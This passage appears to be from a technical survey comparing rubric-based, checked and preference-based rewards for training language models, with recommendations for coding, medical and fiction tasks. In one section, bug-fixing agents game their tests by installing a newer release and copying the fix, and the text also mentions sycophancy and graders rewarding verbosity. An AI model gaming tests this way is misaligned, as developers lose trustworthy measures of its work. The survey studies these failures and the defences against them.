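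### Results so far and missing comparisons

| Study | What it compared | Who or what judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | Rules or human safety ratings, both with a helpfulness reward model | Researchers on the team, with names hidden | Rules: fewer needless refusals. Ratings: fewer unsafe responses |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Preference pairs labelled by checklists or by Skywork | Public benchmarks | Checklists won three tests of stated requirements, Skywork won two general tests |
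| Jia and colleagues | Criteria for each pair or a single-score reward model | Public benchmarks | Criteria won four of five |
| *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* | Rubrics learned from preferences or a preference-trained judge | Public benchmarks | Rubrics won on all seven scores |
| Shen and colleagues | Separate or overall comparisons, both using rubrics | The language model used in training | Separate comparisons won by 1.2 points |
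| *RAR^2* | Two rubric rewards | Experts, with names hidden | The newer reward won clearly |
| *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* | Trained policy or starting model | Non-experts, with names hidden | The trained policy won |

None of these studies had independent people compare a policy trained on checked objectives with one trained only on preferences. None compared the two at equal drift from the starting model over a run long enough for reward hacking to appear. The studies also never gave preference-only training the same written rules, data checking and tuning time as the alternative. None measured sycophancy, although it is the best-documented reason for abandoning preference training.

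One experiment could fill most of these gaps. It would train four copies of the same starting model, each with a different reward: an ordinary preference reward model, a preference reward model whose labellers followed the written standards, the checked objectives alone, and a hybrid. Outside experts would compare checkpoints with similar drift, making about 400 untied comparisons for each pair of policies. Separate tests would measure false claims and agreement with users' mistakes. The run whose labellers followed the written standards matters most, because without it a win for the checked objectives could mean only that their designers had thought harder about what they wanted.

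## Deciding when to adopt it

Developers have to choose a reward now, without the four-way experiment that would settle much of the question. Asking six questions about each objective can help them choose among preference-only training, a hybrid reward, and a fully non-preference reward, which contains no preference reward model.

### Six questions

**Can the objectives be written down?** Chen and colleagues say a rubric needs criteria that are explicit, can be separated, have a stated relationship to each other, and give the same result when someone else checks them. To test this, two specialists can independently write criteria for the same prompts and use them to rank pairs of answers. If the rankings match experts' preferences only half the time, as those from general rubrics for research reports did, the specialists haven't written down what matters. That objective should be trained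 with preference comparisons for now.

**Can a grader check the objectives reliably at an acceptable cost?** Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a cybersecurity task in which the model must write an input that triggers a specific bug. Xiaomi rejected language-model judges because they gave different verdicts on the same input, and instead used a rule that compares the crash's type and location with those in the original bug report. If no such rule exists and the language-model grader stays unreliable, the developer can put the standard into the labellers' instructions.

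A developer has little reason to replace a preference reward unless it has a known fault that stated objectives would fix. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports an audit in which the preference reward model gave at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8% of the responses that broke the company's safety policy. The score therefore can't serve as a safety check, although the figure doesn't show how often those responses outscored compliant ones, which is what matters for GRPO. A separate check of the policy addresses this fault directly. If the fault comes from careless labeling, relabeling the data is the better fix.

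The preference model is worth keeping as a partial safeguard when omitting an objective could cause harm and such omissions are hard to foresee. This might be the case for medical answers, where a response could leave out an emergency, but not for programming contests, where missing code comments harm nobody. Microsoft AI found that rubric graders encouraged longer, more heavily formatted responses, and it countered this with the preference model and automatic length checks.

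**Will the standard change often?** Written criteria are easier to update, because changing a judge's instructions requires no new preference data and no retrained reward model. But the policy still needs more training after each change, so a standard that changes every week belongs in the model's instructions or in a document it can look up, rather than in any reward.

When users legitimately differ in what they want, the reward should cover only shared minimums and leave the rest to them. Applying a single rubric gives everyone the same answer, and training a single preference model averages their preferences. For example, DeepSeek used different length penalties to train three levels of reasoning effort, so users can choose between a quick answer and a thorough one (*DeepSeek-V4* technical report, 2026).

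| Answers to the questions | Design | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Programs can check nearly everything that matters | Fully non-preference | Strong for maths and code |
| Some requirements are checkable, but overall quality is hard to state | Hybrid, with gates for serious requirements | Moderate, mostly from work on safety and refusals |
| The criteria are clear, but only a language model can grade them | Hybrid, at least at first | Mixed: gains on stated requirements, losses on unstated ones |
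| Experts recognise quality but can't state it | Preference-only, or criteria learned from comparisons | Moderate for research reports, weak elsewhere |
| The fault comes from bad labels | Preference-only, with better labels | Weak, because few studies have tried it |
| Users want different things | Shared minimums, with settings for the rest | Weak for checked objectives |

### Competitive programming

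Contest problems state their requirements precisely, and a computer can run the tests. Microsoft AI collected 160,000 problems with time and memory limits, and confirmed that the reference solutions passed every test. Its reward is

(task score) + 0.5 × (language score) − 0.25 × (pass rate) × (length / maximum length)

The language score starts at 1 and loses 0.005 for each non-English word in the reasoning. The length penalty rises with the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, so long reasoning is penalized less on hard problems. At half the maximum length, the penalty is 0.025 if 20% of attempts succeed and 0.1 if 80% do. Microsoft AI dropped the length penalty in the final stage, which allowed responses of up to 128,000 tokens.

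The company trained only on problems with pass rates between 10% and 80%. Suppose a correct program earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and all the language scores are equal. The longest correct response then loses at most 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, leaving at least 0.8, and the upper limit on pass rates keeps the group's average from exceeding 0.8. A correct program therefore never gets a negative advantage for being long, which was the problem Vollmer suspected in the Metis training.

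A reward without a preference model is the right choice for this task, since none of the six questions gives a reason to add one.

This recommendation doesn't extend to all software work. When Xiaomi trained agents to fix bugs in public projects, some installed a newer release of the project and copied the fix, which passed the tests. Xiaomi removed leaked solutions and restricted network access, then had another agent search for remaining exploits until it found none. To check the tests, Xiaomi had an agent attempt each task four times and an auditing model look for wrong solutions that passed and correct ones that failed. Software that people will maintain also has to be readable, which tests don't measure, so a hybrid may suit it better.

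### Medical advice

Physicians can write down many of the requirements for medical advice, such as sending a patient with certain symptoms to hospital. But they can't list every way an answer might mislead a particular patient, and language-model graders make mistakes even on the listed requirements. Training on medical rubrics alone has produced longer answers that recommend the right action less often. Preference training can also reward bad advice, because a patient may prefer reassurance to a correct warning.

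The best choice is therefore a hybrid that uses a gate for dangerous advice, a few criteria for essential content, and clinicians' comparisons for everything else. Patients can judge better than clinicians whether an answer is clear. The developer should first fine-tune the model on expert answers, which improved appropriateness more than any rubric reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

Microsoft AI uses two components that fit this design. If a safety judge finds that a response breaks the policy, the response gets the minimum reward, whatever its other scores. For factual questions, a grader records whether an answer is correct and how confident it sounds. Confident correct answers get the highest reward, hesitant correct ones get less, declining to answer is neutral, and confident errors get the largest penalty. For drug doses, the developer could use the indifference test to set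 that penalty.

The evidence for this recommendation is moderate at best. It supports each component separately, mostly outside medicine, and none of the experiments covered here trained a medical model on the full combination. Another reason to keep the criteria in writing is that a physician can update them when clinical guidelines change.

### Fiction writing

A developer can check that a story is under 1,000 words or stays in the first person, but not that the earlier events justify its ending. Readers also disagree about what makes a story good. Preference comparisons should therefore supply most of the reward, and the labellers should be people who read the genre. Checks should cover only what the user explicitly asked for.

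Some developers write criteria for this kind of work. According to Shan and Shao, the company behind the GLM-5 model lists expressiveness, creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues among its standards for chat and role-play. *Writer-R1* (2026) tested criteria written by a small model as advice for revising drafts. Responses that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp revised with this advice scored 0.864 overall, compared with 0.838 for those revised with criteria curated by people, although they scored lower on length. This result shows that written criteria can help a model revise, but not whether they would still work as a reward over thousands of training steps, when a policy could learn to produce whatever the grader scores as creative.

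Xiaomi faced a similar problem with websites, games and other visual designs. It first refined a rubric for checking whether a design works, follows the instructions, has a sound layout and meets a basic visual standard. Once the rubric was stable, Xiaomi added a grader that compares all the designs in a group and picks out the clearly better and worse ones. A developer training a model to write fiction could do the same, using criteria to set a minimum standard and comparisons to judge quality above it. The evidence for fiction is weak, so this suggestion rests mainly on a judgement about which mistakes would be easier to notice and correct.

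### What developers do now

Three smaller projects are also relevant. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 9 billion parameters that handles text, images and speech. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) and *O-Researcher* (from the phone company OPPO, 2026) describe agents trained to search for sources and write long reports.

| Developer | Tasks | Main objectives | Role of preferences |
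|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Easy to check | Rules and test cases | None |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Hard to check | Rubrics, graded by the policy itself | No single-score reward model |
| Microsoft AI | Maths, science, contest code | Correctness, language, length | None |
| Microsoft AI | Helpfulness and safety | Safety policy, stated constraints, facts, style | Reward model for general quality |
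| Xiaomi | Code, office work, design | Tests and yes/no rubric items | A model compares finished designs |
| Cui and colleagues | Reasoning and instruction following | Accuracy, format, length | Reward model for answer quality |
| Zhu and colleagues | Research reports | Rubric, format, citations, searching | None |
| *O-Researcher* | Research reports | Judged quality, tool use, format | None |

Developers no longer use preference reward models for tasks with checkable answers and keep them mainly to measure general quality. Cui and colleagues also use their preference reward model to stop the model they are training from mixing languages. Shan and Shao warn that companies often document these practices only in part, so a published recipe may leave out components.

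DeepSeek has gone furthest. It trained R1 with a helpfulness reward model, but for V4 the policy itself grades responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to grade as well as to answer. DeepSeek reports that this method improves performance with few human annotations. Other developers should be cautious about copying it, because *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* reports that a small policy got worse when graded by a copy of its starting model. That copy had not been trained to grade, which may explain the difference.

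Microsoft AI gives some objectives priority in two ways. One is the safety gate. The other counts a less important reward only if every response in the group ties on the more important one. If each response independently passes the more important objective 95% of the time, all of them pass in 44% of groups of 16, but in only about 0.1% of groups of 128, the size Microsoft AI gives for its main runs. With groups that large, the less important reward has almost no effect until the policy nearly always meets the more important objective.

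When training MiniCPM-o 4.5, Cui and colleagues left out the length reward for the first 480 steps so that training would converge efficiently. After that, the shortest correct response in a group could gain up to 0.5 and the longest could lose up to 0.5. Wrong answers gained nothing for being short. These bonuses and penalties shrink when the responses have similar lengths, although GRPO's normalisation can undo this if every response is correct.

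In a small experiment, an earlier version of this reward shortened the reasoning by 51% and lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 73.5 to 73.0. The gentler version shortened it by 35% and scored 74.3. Score differences this small could be due to chance, but under the earlier version, accuracy also improved more slowly during training and then fell slightly. The experiment supports starting with a mild length reward, though it doesn't test the 480-step delay separately.

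**Weights for research agents.** The reward in Zhu and colleagues is

0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

The rubric has the largest weight because it is the main measure of whether the report brings the evidence together. With weights of 0.5 for the rubric and 0.2 for citations, a report with worthless citations can make up for them by scoring 40 points higher on the rubric. A developer whose readers rely on the citations should probably use a gate instead.

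*O-Researcher* gives a weight of 0.6 to a judge's rating of the report, 0.2 to tool use and 0.2 to format. The tool-use score depends on the number of searches or the number of pages opened, whichever is smaller. The score rises from 0 when that number is two to 1 when it is eight, then drops to −1 at nine. Going from eight to nine therefore lowers the total reward by 0.4, which is two thirds of the maximum reward for report quality. A gradual decline would discourage excessive searching without penalizing one extra search so heavily.

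### Adopting it in stages

A developer with a working preference reward can replace it gradually, and stop at any stage where the evidence turns against the change.

| Stage | Continue if | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|
| Score existing outputs | Grading errors are within limits set beforehand, and the scores rank answers much as experts do | Two rounds of rewriting don't fix the grader, or the model already meets the objective almost every time |
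| Add one objective to the preference reward | The objective improves on new prompts and experts see no loss of quality | An independent grader's scores fall as the reward rises, another objective drops below its minimum, or experts prefer the old reward's policy |
| Reduce the preference weight | The known fault shrinks and experts still see no loss | Experts prefer the policy with the higher weight, an unlisted fault appears, or the reduction brings no benefit |

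The first stage involves no training, so abandoning the method there wastes the least work. The developer scores stored answers, including many bad ones, and checks whether the preference model already ranks compliant answers above the others. Xiaomi adds two useful checks. It repeats each language-model judgement with the same model and with different ones, because disagreement often reveals an ambiguous criterion. It also writes solutions that look correct but don't do the task, to see whether they pass.

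In the second stage, a control copy of the model should train for the same number of steps on the old reward, so that the developer can separate the effect of the new objective from the effect of more training. It makes sense to start with objectives that a program can check and to add a length objective only after accuracy has levelled off. Experts then compare the two policies' outputs without seeing the criteria. With 400 untied comparisons, a win rate below 45% for the new policy is a good reason to stop. A result just above 45% doesn't prove that the policies are equally good, so medical and legal developers should set a stricter limit or collect more comparisons.

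In the third stage, the developer can try preference weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, starting each run from the same checkpoint. Normalisation can cancel a change in weight, so the developer should log how much of the advantage still comes from the preference model. If a new fault appears, the developer restores the previous weight, writes a criterion for the fault and takes that criterion through the first stage.

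Many projects should stop before the preference score's weight reaches zero. Those that reach zero should keep calculating the score, because a sudden fall may be an early sign of a missing criterion. The developers' reports support parts of this sequence, but none tests all of it, and the numerical limits are only reasonable starting points.

### Running costs and accountability

Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, and grading took 12.7% of that, or about $330,000. Generating responses and updating the model took about 44% each. These figures cover computing but exclude the work of writing and auditing tasks. Smaller projects can pay far less. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Gemma 4 26B could grade 96,000 responses in about 14 hours on one H100 GPU.

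Preference models also require ongoing compute and labor. Microsoft AI runs its reward model once for every response in a group, and each run takes all the group's responses as input. The company also has to collect new comparisons when its standards change. With a written criterion, the recurring work is mostly experts checking the grader after each change to the policy, the criterion or the grading model.

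Better criteria can also reduce the computing needed for training. Zhu and colleagues first break a topic into smaller questions that a collection of documents can answer. They then write both the research request and its rubric from those questions, so the rubric includes nothing that the request left out. Using about 9,000 such tasks, no expert annotation and 750 GPU-hours, they trained a model that matched or beat DR Tulu, a similar open model that took about 13 times as many GPU-hours. The two projects differed in other ways, so better rubrics may explain only part of the reduction.

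Written objectives also make it easier to establish who is responsible for a failure. If a medical assistant approves a dangerous drug, investigators can check whether the criterion was missing, the grader misjudged the answer, or points from other criteria outweighed the mistake. Each fault has a different remedy and usually a different person responsible for it. With only a preference model, investigators can see that the dangerous answer scored well, but not which standard the labellers applied.

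Such an investigation requires the weights, the separate scores and the exact version of the grader, as well as the criteria. This is harder with a design like DeepSeek's, in which the grader changes along with the policy, because the grader may apply the same written rule differently a hundred steps later. A developer who uses such a grader should save a copy at every checkpoint and regularly rescore a fixed set of answers to detect changes in how it applies the rules.
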